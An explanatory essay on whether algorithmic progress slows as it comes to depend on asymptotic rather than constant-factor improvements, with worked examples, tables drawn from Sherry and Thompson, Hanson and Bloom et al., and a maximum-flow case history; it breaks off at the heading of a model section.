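# Whether algorithmic progress slows as it comes to depend on asymptotic breakthroughs

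## Constant factors, growth rates and how algorithmic progress is measured

An algorithm is an exact, finite procedure for solving a problem, such as putting a list in order or finding the shortest route between two towns. Most problems have several algorithms, and some take far less work than others. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of procedures that solve the same problem with less work. Along with better hardware, it is one of the main reasons computation gets cheaper. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of this progress through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. It groups algorithms that solve the same problem into families, 113 in all. The family for sorting by comparison has 18 members, including bubble sort and merge sort.

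### Running time and big-O notation

Problem size, written n, is the amount of input an algorithm must handle, such as the number of items to sort. Running time is the number of elementary steps (additions, comparisons, reads, writes) the algorithm takes on an input of that size, usually in the worst case. Counting steps instead of seconds lets algorithms be compared without regard to the speed of any particular computer.

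*Complexity Models*, a chapter of Algorithmica's online textbook, analyzes the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which requires n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions. If a multiplication takes three processor cycles and an addition takes one, the total is 4n³ − n² cycles. At n = 1,000, the n² term changes the total by only 0.025%, and the factor of 4 depends on the processor, so computer scientists usually drop both and keep n³.

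*Big-O notation* (Black, 2008), an entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's dictionary of algorithms, defines f(n) = O(g(n)) to mean that there are positive constants c and k such that 0 ≤ f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ k. For example, n² + 3n + 4 is O(n²) because it stays below 2n² once n passes 10. Strictly, this is only an upper bound, so an algorithm that takes n steps is also O(n²), but most writers use the notation for the actual growth rate. Big-O notation leaves out the leading constant, which is the fixed multiplier in front of the growth term, such as the 4 in 4n³.

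According to Algorithmica, engineers in the 1960s had problems of fixed length to solve and cared more about 3 × 3 tables than n × n ones. Computer scientists turned to growth rates once they became confident that machines would keep getting faster and inputs larger. Some still dislike that big O notation leaves out constant factors. Lipton (2015), in *Is It New?*, reports the view of Donald Knuth, who founded much of the field, that the notation often hides important information. Knuth would rather know that quicksort, a common sorting method, makes about 2n ln n − (8/3)n comparisons on average than only that it is O(n log n).

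A constant-factor improvement divides an algorithm's running time by about the same number at every problem size, while an asymptotic improvement makes running time grow more slowly with problem size, for example as n log n instead of n².

Some problems have no room left for asymptotic improvement because their best algorithms already match a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm for the problem can have a growth rate below a stated level. For example, any method that sorts by comparing items needs on the order of n log n comparisons, and merge sort already achieves that rate. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites earlier surveys in which around half of the problems already had algorithms with the best possible growth rate. Programmers can still make constant-factor improvements to such algorithms.

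### A worked example

Suppose method A sorts n items in n² steps, and someone then discovers method B, which takes 100 n log₂ n steps. Log₂ n is the number of times you halve n to reach 1, which is about 10 for a thousand, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. Suppose also that a programmer tunes A to run three times faster at every size. The table gives the number of steps.

| Problem size | A | Tuned A | B | Speedup from tuning | Speedup from A to B |
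|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 66,000 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 330,000 | 1 million | 3 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 330 billion | 2 billion | 3 | about 500 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 trillion | 3 | about 334,000 |

B has the larger leading constant and is slower on short lists. A and B take the same time when n = 100 log₂ n, just below n = 1,000. This is the crossover size, above which an asymptotically better algorithm is faster in practice. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, A would take almost 32 years to process a billion items, the tuned A more than ten years, and B 50 minutes.

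The tuning still matters to some users. It raises the crossover size to about 3,500, and someone who never sorts more than 2,000 items benefits from tuning A but not from switching to B. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) quotes the programmer Rob Pike on such cases: "Fancy algorithms are slow when N is small, and N is usually small."

The crossover size depends on how far apart the growth rates are. Bentley's *Algorithm Design Techniques*, a column from the 1980s, compares methods for finding which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. To try to make the leading constants as unequal as he could, Bentley ran a method with n³ growth in tuned code on a Cray-1 supercomputer, and a method with linear growth, proportional to n, in interpreted BASIC on a Radio Shack home computer. The constants differed by a factor of 6.5 million. But the growth rates differ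 by a factor of n², so the home computer matches the Cray's time when n reaches the square root of 6.5 million, or about 2,500, where both take about fifty seconds. At n = 1 million, the home computer would need 5.4 hours and the Cray 95 years.

When two algorithms' growth rates are close, the crossover size can be larger than any real input. Dijkstra's algorithm of 1959 finds shortest paths through a network, and on a sparse network of n points (one with few links per point) its running time grows as n log n. In 2025 Duan and others published a method whose running time grows as n (log n)^(2/3), an improvement of only the cube root of log n. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, calculated that if the new method's leading constant is r times Dijkstra's, the new method is faster only when log₂ n exceeds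 r³. The crossover size is then 256 points for r = 2 and about 10³⁸ for r = 5. When they ran both methods on random networks of about 34 million points, the new one took 84 seconds and Dijkstra's took 22. They estimate that the crossover size for their worst-case version is far above 10⁶⁷.

### Speedups multiply, and a rate needs a problem size

The speedup from one algorithm to another is the old number of steps divided by the new. Speedups from successive improvements multiply. For Bentley's problem, Sherry and Thompson list a brute-force method with n³ growth in 1977, followed by n² and n log n methods within two years and a linear method in 1982. At n = 1 million, ignoring leading constants, the three improvements give speedups of 1 million, about 50,000 and about 20, or 10¹² combined.

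Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In powers of ten, the steps contribute 6, 4.7 and 1.3, which add up to 12. On this scale, the threefold tuning of method A contributes 0.48 at every problem size. The change from A to B contributes 0 at n = 1,000, 2.7 at one million and 5.5 at one billion.

A yearly rate comes from spreading the total evenly over time. If an improvement takes t years to arrive, Sherry and Thompson calculate

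yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1.

Suppose B arrives twenty years after A. That one discovery gives no progress over those years on lists of a thousand items, 36% a year on lists of a million and 89% a year on lists of a billion. The threefold tuning, spread over the same period, comes to 5.6% a year at every size. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a problem size. Sherry and Thompson give their rates for n of a thousand, a million and a billion, and *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) applies the same formula at the same sizes to algorithms' memory use. Problem size matters just as much in real algorithm families. For nearest-neighbor search, which looks for the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson put the total improvement at 15-fold for n = 100 and about 4 million-fold for n = 100 million.

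These figures leave out leading constants. In the invented example, leaving them out would give a speedup of 50,000 instead of 500 at a problem size of one million. Sherry and Thompson checked the effect by reconstructing step counts with constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their families, and the improvements were nearly identical to those calculated without constants. They concede that constants may matter more in the families they could not reconstruct. The asymptotically fastest methods for matrix multiplication have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had implemented them.

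The measured rate also depends on the years chosen, because asymptotic improvements arrive in rare jumps. The 10¹²-fold gain on Bentley's problem averages about 250-fold a year over the five years from 1977 to 1982, but 93% a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019. After 1982 the rate is zero and will remain zero, since any correct method has to read all n numbers. One family is little evidence of whether progress in general is slowing. Judging that requires an average over many families or a long period.

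### What it means for progress to slow

Whether progress slows can depend on the measure, even when the problem size and years are fixed. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, warns that when progress slows by one measure, it always accelerates by another. In her example, as a chess program gets faster, the number of board positions it examines grows exponentially, the number of moves ahead it looks grows logarithmically, and its Elo rating, a score of playing strength based on results, grows linearly.

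The three descriptions are easier to compare with numbers. Grace cites an estimate that a program must become six times faster to search one level deeper, and an experiment in which each extra level added around 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. If a program in that range searches five levels and doubles its speed every year, after five years it will examine 32 times as many positions, search about two levels deeper and have gained somewhat under 400 points. Its search depth rises by 0.39 of a level each year, which is 7.7% in the first year and only 5.9% in the fifth. Above a rating of 2,000, each further level added fewer points, so the same doubling in speed would look like a slowdown in Elo as well.

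No measure is correct for every purpose, and Grace advises choosing one that tracks what people care about. Here, that is the time a computation takes. From here on, "progress slows" means that the yearly percentage speedup at a stated problem size falls. A program whose running time halves every year, from 100 seconds to 50 to 25, saves fewer seconds each time, but by this definition its progress is steady at 100% a year. A field that goes from 30% to 10% a year has slowed, although its programs are still getting faster.

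Asymptotic analysis is hard to carry out on systems as complicated as neural networks, so instead of counting steps, researchers estimate the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new training method cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that this estimate can be just as sensitive to how progress is measured: in one analysis of image recognition, the time it took for the required computation to halve varied by about a factor of ten depending on the level of performance chosen.

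The question is whether the yearly percentage speedup falls as progress comes to depend more on asymptotic improvements and less on constant-factor ones. According to the asymptotic-gains argument, it need not fall, because people keep solving larger problems, and an asymptotic improvement gives a larger speedup on a larger problem. The rare-breakthrough objection concerns the discovery rate, the number of asymptotic improvements found per year. On this view, growing dependence on asymptotic improvements is a sign that progress will slow, because few researchers can make the theoretical breakthroughs they require.

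## The argument that asymptotic gains keep progress fast

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms seemed to have improved at roughly the same rate as computer hardware, which had become about a million times cheaper in four decades. The similarity was puzzling because huge companies make hardware through large, coordinated research programs, while algorithms, as Hanson described it, come from many small artisans who copy each other and mostly work on their own narrow problems.

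Hanson quoted several comparisons, including these three. The yearly rates follow from the formula in the previous section.

| Task | Years | Speedup from hardware | Speedup from algorithms | Yearly rate, hardware | Yearly rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 58% | 104% |
| Solving sparse linear equations | 25 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 45% | 74% |
| Simulating many bodies that attract each other | 30 | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 71% | 115% |

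Algorithms improve faster each time, but their yearly rate is always less than twice the other, which is how close Hanson thought the rates were.

The evidence for the coincidence is thin. The production-planning figures come from a 2010 report by a council of scientists advising the US president, and Sherry and Thompson object that the council drew a broad conclusion from linear solvers alone. Hanson also quoted a draft of Grace's report, which credited hardware with roughly half the progress in a set of physics simulations, but those simulations had been picked because software had improved them. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which summarizes the finished report, estimates "with low confidence" that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. Hanson's explanations are still useful if the match is only approximate, because they describe how better hardware could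 lead to better algorithms.

### Hanson's explanations

Hanson considered four explanations. Hardware and algorithms are both digital, which may make formal reasoning about them easier, but plenty of other digital technologies have improved more slowly. Researchers in both fields use software, but accounts of the fields rarely give better software tools much credit. New algorithms might make each generation of hardware possible, but that was not what Hanson had heard. A reader replied that chip makers do rely on algorithms to design lithography masks, lay out circuits and find defects, though the reader knew this mainly from a former colleague.

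Hanson preferred the explanation that better hardware leads to better algorithms. There may always be decent ideas for algorithms that are hard to explore on slow machines. Faster machines let researchers try more of these ideas, and some beat the best existing method. If so, he argued, governments should subsidize hardware research ahead of algorithm research, because better algorithms will follow anyway. He also expected progress on serial algorithms to slow along with progress on serial hardware.

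In an addendum, Hanson suggested another way for hardware to drive progress. People might already have known of better algorithms that could not work on smaller hardware. Algorithms differ in their initial overhead as well as their growth rate, and programmers may have been switching slowly to algorithms with more overhead. Better hardware would then let people use algorithms they already knew, rather than help researchers discover new ones as in the first account, so software could keep getting faster in years when nobody discovers anything.

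If the overhead is memory, an algorithm would have to wait for machines with more memory, because a method that needs ten gigabytes cannot run on a machine with one. If the overhead is running time, however, a processor that is ten times faster speeds up the old method and the new one equally, so the crossover size stays the same. In the sorting example from the previous section, method A takes n² steps and method B takes 100 n log₂ n. On a list of 500 items, A is faster on any machine. Faster processors make B the better choice only if people use them to sort longer lists.

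### Why faster computers make efficient algorithms matter more

Textbooks have long assumed that people use faster computers to solve larger problems. OpenDSA's *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a chapter of an online course, describes someone whose computer sorts 10,000 records during a lunch break. Given a machine ten times as fast, this person hopes to sort 100,000 records in the same time rather than finish early. Whether that is possible depends on the algorithm.

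In *The Design and Analysis of Computer Algorithms* (1974), Alfred Aho, John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman argued that much faster computers make efficient algorithms more important. Videla quotes the passage in *On the speed of Algorithms and Faster Hardware*. To show why, Aho and his coauthors took five algorithms with different growth rates and asked how much larger a problem each could solve on a machine ten times as fast. The table below shows this for one hour of computing, on an old machine that takes one step per millisecond and a new one that takes ten.

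| Steps needed | Largest problem, old machine | Largest problem, new machine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 3.6 million | 36 million | 10 times |
| n log₂ n | 204,000 | 1.74 million | 8.5 times |
| n² | 1,897 | 6,000 | 3.16 times |
| n³ | 153 | 330 | 2.15 times |
| 2ⁿ | 21 | 25 | 3.3 items, before rounding |

The old machine performs 3.6 million steps in an hour and the new one performs 36 million. If the number of steps grows as n², the new machine can handle √10, or about 3.16, times as many items in that hour. If it grows as n³, the increase is the cube root of 10, or about 2.15 times. If it grows as 2ⁿ, each additional item doubles the work, so the new machine can handle only about 3.3 more items.

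Leading constants make little difference to these ratios. In Chalmers' *Growth rates*, part of a university course text, a machine ten times faster lets a method that needs 10n steps for n items handle 10,000 items instead of 1,000, and one that needs 20n steps handle 5,000 instead of 500. The second method handles half as many items on either machine, but both improve tenfold.

So the people with the best algorithms get the most from new hardware. On the old machine, switching from the n³ method to the n² method lets a user solve a problem 12 times as large in an hour. On the new machine, the same switch lets them solve one 18 times as large. OpenDSA compares n² with n log n, ignoring constants, and calculates that anyone whose problems have more than 58 items gains more from changing algorithms than from buying a computer ten times as fast.

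The table also shows the best reason to expect asymptotic improvements to keep progress going. Each tenfold improvement in hardware increases the problem size 2.15-fold with the n³ method and 3.16-fold with the n² method. An asymptotic improvement therefore makes problem sizes grow faster from then on, while a constant-factor improvement allows only a one-time increase. Larger problems, in turn, make the next asymptotic improvement more valuable.

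### Pike's rule

Another reader answered Hanson by citing two of Rob Pike's rules from *Notes on Programming in C*. Pike tells programmers to measure before tuning for speed, and to avoid sophisticated algorithms, which have large leading constants, unless they know that their inputs will often be large. For everyday problems, he writes, ordinary binary trees are always faster than splay trees, which rearrange themselves at every lookup. He adds that fancy algorithms have more bugs and are much harder to implement.

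The reader used Pike's rule, which might seem to count against asymptotic improvements, to explain why they arrive when they do. If n used to be small, programmers were right to ignore the fancy algorithms. Now n is larger, and "we have better algorithms now entirely because we finally need them." As a test, the reader suggested asking whether today's algorithms would have helped with the problems of twenty years ago. The reader strongly suspected that in the vast majority of cases they would not have, but gave no measurements.

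The sorting example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user's machine can take 490,000 steps in the time the user is willing to wait. Method A can then sort 700 items and method B about 540, so the user chooses A. On a machine ten times as fast, A can sort about 2,200 items and B about 4,100. B is now the better choice, and on a list of 2,200 items it takes half as long as A. Switching to B makes the user's software twice as fast at that size without any new research, since B could have been published decades earlier.

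### Three different claims

People who argue that larger problems keep progress fast may mean that new discoveries become more valuable, that old discoveries keep producing gains, or that shelved algorithms become usable. A researcher can distinguish these claims by timing last year's software and this year's on the same machine, using a problem of the size people solve this year.

An asymptotic discovery gives a larger speedup on larger problems. Replacing sorting algorithm A with algorithm B, for example, makes sorting about 500 times faster for a million items and about 334,000 times faster for a billion. If problems grow while discoveries become rarer, each discovery brings a larger speedup, and the average yearly rate of progress may hold up. Measuring progress at a fixed problem size would miss this effect. This argument is the most direct reply to the worry that discoveries are becoming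 rarer, but it works only if the speedups grow fast enough to make up for the longer waits between discoveries.

Even after everyone has switched to B, its advantage over A rises from 500-fold to 334,000-fold as lists grow from a million items to a billion. Aho, Hopcroft and Ullman's argument establishes this, and it is a good reason to care about efficient algorithms. But it gives no reason to expect further speedups, because the growing advantage is over a method that nobody uses any more. If people used B last year and use it again this year, a list of a billion items takes the same number of steps both times, and the year's algorithmic progress is zero. The old discovery does let problem sizes grow faster as hardware improves, which can make new discoveries more valuable and shelved algorithms usable.

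When a shelved algorithm comes into use, as in Hanson's addendum and the reader's reply, people's software does get faster. A well-known candidate is the matrix multiplication method Volker Strassen discovered in 1968. McGeoch (2001), in *Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, reports that multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ − n² arithmetic operations with the schoolbook method and fewer than 7n^2.808 − 6n² with Strassen's. Strassen's method uses fewer operations once n is greater than 654. By these formulas, the schoolbook method needs about 1.7 times as many operations at n = 10,000 and about 4 times as many at n = 1 million. A programmer whose matrices had 500 rows in 1968 had no reason to use Strassen's method, but one whose matrices have 10,000 rows today does, if operation counts are a fair guide to running time.

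A stock of such algorithms could keep software getting faster for years after theorists had stopped finding new ones. Sherry and Thompson's historical rates would not show this, because they record an improvement when someone discovers it, not when programmers adopt it. Without new discoveries, though, the stock would eventually run out.

### What each claim depends on

The full argument rests on three premises: problem sizes keep growing, asymptotic improvements remain to be found or adopted, and the leading constants of the better algorithms do not cancel the gain. The three claims depend on these premises to different degrees.

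| Claim | Do problem sizes have to keep growing? | Do asymptotic improvements have to remain? | What must be true of leading constants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New discoveries are worth more | Yes | Yes, to be found | Real problems are well above the crossover size |
| Old discoveries keep paying off | Yes | No | Real problems are already above the crossover size |
| Shelved algorithms become usable | Yes, until they pass the crossover size | Yes, to be adopted | Large enough to have delayed adoption, but small enough for real problems to reach the crossover size |

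All three claims depend on problem sizes growing, which more computing power does not guarantee. Chalmers' *Motivation*, from the same course text, claims that people have always used extra computing power to tackle more complex problems. It lists more sophisticated user interfaces, larger problem sizes and previously infeasible problems. Of these, only larger problem sizes directly increase n for an existing algorithm. Another of Hanson's readers thought programmers had used faster hardware to save themselves effort on most software.

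Work can also grow while n stays the same. Cook (2012), in *Fancy algorithms are slow when n is small*, points out that someone might sort more lists rather than longer ones, such as a billion lists of 40 items each. A takes 1,600 steps on each list and B takes about 21,000. At a billion steps a second, the whole job takes A about 27 minutes and B almost six hours. With ten billion lists, both times increase tenfold and B is still 13 times slower, because each list is still below the crossover size.

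For some problems, faster hardware barely increases the size n that can be solved. The Chalmers text claims that most interesting problems are like this, which seems at odds with its claim that people keep solving larger ones. With a 2ⁿ method, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. An algorithm with polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, would make much larger cases solvable, but someone has to discover it first.

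Larger problems make a new asymptotic improvement more valuable, but they add less value as the best known algorithm gets closer to its lower bound. Suppose an algorithm has to read every item, so its running time cannot grow more slowly than n. Ignoring constants, going from n² to n log n gives a speedup of 50,000 at a million items and about 33 million at a billion, so making the problem a thousand times larger makes that discovery about 670 times as valuable. Once the n log n algorithm is in use, the only step left is to linear time. That gives a speedup of 20 at a million items and 30 at a billion, so the same growth in problem size makes this discovery only one and a half times as valuable. The argument is therefore much stronger for a problem that people still solve with an n³ method than for one they already solve in n log n.

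The evidence on leading constants supports the case for progress from new discoveries more than the case for progress from shelved algorithms. Sherry and Thompson found larger gains at larger problem sizes, and including leading constants barely changed the gains in the families they could check. In families that went from exponential to polynomial growth, the leading constant fell by 28% on average. New discoveries that look much faster on paper therefore usually need far fewer steps even when constants are counted. But an algorithm whose constant is no larger than its predecessor's should be faster on all but very small problems, so there is little reason to shelve it. In most families, running time probably would not have made most new algorithms useless twenty years earlier.

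Step counts alone do not show whether an algorithm is practical, since it may also need more memory or a programmer willing to write it. Large constants may also be more common in the families that Sherry and Thompson could not check. Shelved algorithms are therefore probably concentrated in some families, such as matrix multiplication, and many of them may never be used. McGeoch writes that the methods that improved on Strassen's growth rate have little practical use and that even writing an error-free program for one would be daunting. Growth in real networks will not make the worst-case version of the 2025 shortest-path method worth using either.

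## The argument that dependence on rare breakthroughs slows progress

Larger problems make an asymptotic improvement worth more, but somebody still has to find it. The rare-breakthrough objection is about how few people can.

According to this argument, progress slows once a field has used up the gains from tuning, which makes a program faster without changing its growth rate. Most competent programmers can tune a slow program by rewriting its inner loop, storing data in the order in which the program reads it, or moving the arithmetic to a graphics chip. People do this work first because it takes days or weeks and usually succeeds. The gains are limited, however, since a program that uses 2% of a processor's capacity can become at most 50 times faster through better use of that processor. After that, large software gains have to come from better growth rates, which require a new idea about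 the problem itself. Few theorists can produce one, and they may take decades. A rising share of asymptotic improvements is therefore a sign that a field has used up its tuning and now depends on a slower source of progress.

Nobody seems to have published the objection in exactly this form, but *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson et al., 2020) comes near it. The paper discusses what will make computers faster once chip makers can no longer shrink transistors. It predicts substantial gains from software, algorithms and hardware design, but predicts that they will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will suffer diminishing returns. This forecast covers all three sources together rather than asymptotic improvements alone.

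Sherry and Thompson come closest to making this argument about asymptotic improvements. They found that the share of algorithm families improved in each decade has fallen since the 1970s, and they suggest that researchers may already have made the easy innovations. Those that remain would then be harder to find or bring smaller gains. But Sherry and Thompson do not compare asymptotic improvements with tuning, or argue that growing dependence on them predicts a slowdown.

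### Does tuning run out?

Brian, a blogger, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the release of GPT-4 that engineers had already made the easy gains from tuning kernels, the small programs that carry out a machine-learning model's basic operations on a graphics chip, and had few gains left to make. They had replaced slow, automatically generated code with kernels written for the purpose, a change they could make only once. An expert's kernel might be slightly faster than a junior engineer's, but both are far faster than the generated code. Brian also forecast a general slowdown in AI, which has not happened in the years since.

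According to the same article, engineers write kernels for particular operations, so a model that uses new operations starts out with slow code. More generally, each new algorithm or kind of chip gives programmers more to tune.

Tuning can also determine whether an asymptotic improvement is useful. In the earlier sorting example, a programmer who halves the leading constant of B, the n log n method, doubles its speed and lowers the crossover size from about 1,000 items to about 440. Nobody could tune B until it was discovered, so the discovery created more opportunities for tuning.

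The limit may also be a long way off. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether complexity theory limits artificial intelligence, Gwern argues that carefully optimized code, efficient cache use and specialized hardware can together bring gains of several orders of magnitude. Some constant-factor work is also hard. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that many theorists are best known for reducing the constant factor of algorithms whose growth rate was already optimal, as in sorting.

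So tuning one program for one machine eventually stops producing gains, but it is much less clear that the same is true across a field that keeps changing its programs and machines.

### Do asymptotic improvements need new theory?

Many asymptotic improvements do not depend on rare breakthroughs. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's collection of cases from work, describes a program that took on the order of n⁴ steps, where n was the number of friends a person had. "A bit of thought" reduced that to n², a speedup of about 250,000-fold for someone with 500 friends. The programmer also describes inverting matrices made up mostly of zeros, where skipping the zeros can cut the work from n³ to roughly n. According to the post, the most common case in software engineering is probably adding an index to a database so that it doesn't have to read every row. This can take a query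 from n² steps to n, or from n to a constant number.

These programmers improved their own software with a method that was already known or easy to work out. A defender of the objection can accept this and make a narrower claim, that improving the best known algorithm for a well-studied problem requires new theory.

The history of maximum flow supports the narrower claim. Maximum flow is the problem of finding the most material that can move through a network from a source to a destination when each link has a limited capacity. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Achieve 'Absurdly Fast' Algorithm for Network Flow* (2022), progress stalled for decades while researchers looked for structure in one part of the network at a time. It resumed after Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used techniques from calculus in 2003 to solve a related problem about electrical flow. In 2022, a team of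 six combined the two approaches in an algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links. Spielman had been inclined to believe that such a good algorithm did not exist.

The objection therefore applies to the best known algorithms in well-studied families. It has little bearing on software that can still be sped up with known methods, such as indexing a database.

### A small number of researchers does not make progress slow down

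Suppose only a hundred people can improve the best known algorithms, and they make two discoveries of the same size every year. Progress may be slow, but its rate stays constant. A field that loses its gains from tuning will slow once, when those gains end, and then continue at the lower rate. The discovery rate itself will fall only if discoveries become harder or the number of researchers shrinks.

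If researchers have "fished out" the easy discoveries, that would explain why the rate falls. Sherry and Thompson take the term from a 1997 paper by the economist Samuel Kortum. In a simple model of fishing-out, researchers try 100 ideas a year, which vary at random in quality, and an idea counts as a discovery only if it beats every earlier one. The tenth idea has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Adding up these chances gives about 7.5 discoveries in the first ten years and only 0.7 in the next ten. Researchers must then try 2,000 more ideas to make another 0.7 discoveries, and 4,000 more to make the next 0.7. In this model, a steady flow of discoveries requires research effort to double every decade.

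The model assumes ideas always come from the same pool. A new technique can open another pool, as calculus did for maximum flow, and the early discoveries from it may again be easy.

### Research productivity across the economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in a range of industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the product of two quantities:

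growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips, the growth is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues calculate that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. They also found research productivity falling sharply elsewhere, and Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes the same pattern of rising research effort across varied fields.

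Harder discoveries require more research effort, but they slow progress only if that effort fails to grow fast enough to compensate. Chip makers, for example, kept up the pace of Moore's law by employing more people as improvements became harder to find.

A shortage of theorists would matter here. Chip makers could multiply their research staff by 18, but a field that depends on a few exceptional people may be unable to do the same. The objection is most convincing when it combines the claim that discoveries are getting harder with the claim that the supply of people able to make them cannot grow to match. Bloom and colleagues provide evidence by analogy for the first claim but none for the second.

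Economists still disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, built a 45-year record of patenting by all US firms and found that patents per unit of research input had increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labor productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

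These replies matter less for algorithms than for the economy. A patent count weights minor and major ideas equally, so it cannot rule out smaller gains per idea. Difficulty in selling ideas could explain why firms grow more slowly, but it could not directly explain a fall in asymptotic improvements, because Sherry and Thompson count those improvements whether or not anybody adopts them.

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short forum post, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find in the sense Bloom and colleagues mean, but argues that people also become better at finding them and devote more effort to it, so growth depends on the balance. It adds that growth has accelerated over the long run, which suggests that the ability to find ideas has usually increased faster than the difficulty. This is a reason to doubt that harder discoveries must slow progress, although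 growth across the whole economy is weak evidence about a small field such as algorithm theory.

### Hard to find, or none left?

Another of Hanson's readers raised a different objection, that an n log n algorithm leaves no room for massive improvement if the problem requires looking at every item. No amount of talent can overcome such a lower bound, whereas more researchers or better tools might produce an algorithm that is merely hard to find.

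Both explanations predict that discoveries will become less frequent, so a falling discovery rate doesn't favor either one. In an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson suggested that researchers had already made the easy discoveries or had turned to approximate algorithms, which give nearly correct answers. The published version adds the possibility that some algorithms were already optimal. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) writes that the slowdown may be "a triumph in disguise", having judged 64% of the same families optimal and another 15% close to optimal.

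It can take decades to learn whether a better algorithm is hard to find or doesn't exist. Sequence alignment, as Liu describes it, is the problem of finding how many single-character edits it takes to turn one string of text into another. Researchers had an n² algorithm by 1968. In 2015, two teams showed that no algorithm could have a substantially lower growth rate if a widely believed conjecture is true. For the 47 years in between, researchers could have thought a better algorithm was merely hard to find, when there was probably none. In maximum flow, by contrast, researchers stuck at a growth rate of m^1.33, where m is the number of links, began to wonder whether they had reached a fundamental limit. The 2022 algorithm showed that they had not.

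Even a proven lower bound applies only to the problem as stated, and Gwern lists several ways around such bounds. Sorting by comparison takes on the order of n log n steps, but a program that sorts only numbers can use their digits and finish in roughly linear time. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities can take impractically long in the worst case, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A user who can accept an approximate answer like this still gets a speedup. Sherry and Thompson's data would not include that speedup, because they count only exact algorithms and judge them by the worst case.

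### Rare discoveries may be irregular

Discoveries that arrive at long, uneven intervals are rare whether or not their average rate is falling. *Fundamental algorithm gets first improvement in 10 years* (Hardesty, 2010) reported that new maximum-flow algorithms used to appear once or twice a year, and that the pace slowed as researchers came to understand the problem better. That slowdown looks like fishing-out, but the growth rates that Quanta Magazine reports for networks with low-capacity links follow a different pattern. The speedups below are for a network of a million links and ignore leading constants.

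| Date | Running time grows as | Speedup over the previous algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | m² | |
| 1970 | m^1.5 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | m^1.43 | 2.6 |
| After 2013 | m^1.33 | 4 |
| 2022 | almost m | about 95 |

Progress by this measure averaged 64% a year from 1956 to 1970 and then stopped for 43 years. An observer in 2012 could reasonably have concluded that it had ended. Over the next ten years, running time fell another 1,000-fold, which brings the average from 1970 to 2022 to 14% a year. Progress after 1970 was therefore slower on average as well as irregular. The later gains were smaller still in practice, because the 2022 algorithm, when it appeared, was faster only on networks far larger than any in real use.

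Overall progress can be steady even if improvements within each algorithm family are far apart, because irregular discoveries average out across many families. If each of Sherry and Thompson's 113 families improved at random times, once every 50 years on average, there would be more than two improvements a year in total.

Working software may also improve without such long waits. Grace studied six domains, including chess programs and solvers for logic problems, and AI Impacts concluded from them that algorithmic improvements appear "relatively incremental". Grace measured how well programs performed in practice, where many small changes can add up, while Sherry and Thompson recorded only changes in worst-case growth rates.

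### A rising share does not mean a falling total

Even if tuning is running out and theorists are scarce, a rising share of progress from asymptotic improvements does not reliably indicate that progress is slowing. On a logarithmic scale, total progress is the sum of tuning gains and asymptotic gains. The asymptotic share can rise because tuning gains shrink while asymptotic gains stay the same, which slows total progress, or because asymptotic gains grow while tuning gains stay the same, which speeds it up.

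A rising share of progress from asymptotic improvements could mean that programmers have run out of things to tune. The share can also rise without any change in what researchers discover, because larger problems increase the speedup from asymptotic improvements but not from tuning.

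## Where the two arguments conflict

The asymptotic-gains argument concerns how much each discovery improves performance, while the rare-breakthrough objection concerns how often discoveries occur. Average progress depends on both. A field that doubles the speed of its programs every year progresses as fast, on average, as one that makes them 1,024 times faster once a decade. If discoveries become rarer but more valuable, both arguments start from true premises, and determining which effect is larger requires quantifying them.

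*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990) divides economic growth in a similar way. In its model, each innovation makes earlier ones obsolete, and the average growth rate depends partly on the size and likelihood of innovations. With algorithms, the size of an innovation also depends on the problem, because the same discovery gives a larger speedup when the problem size n is larger.

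### A simple model

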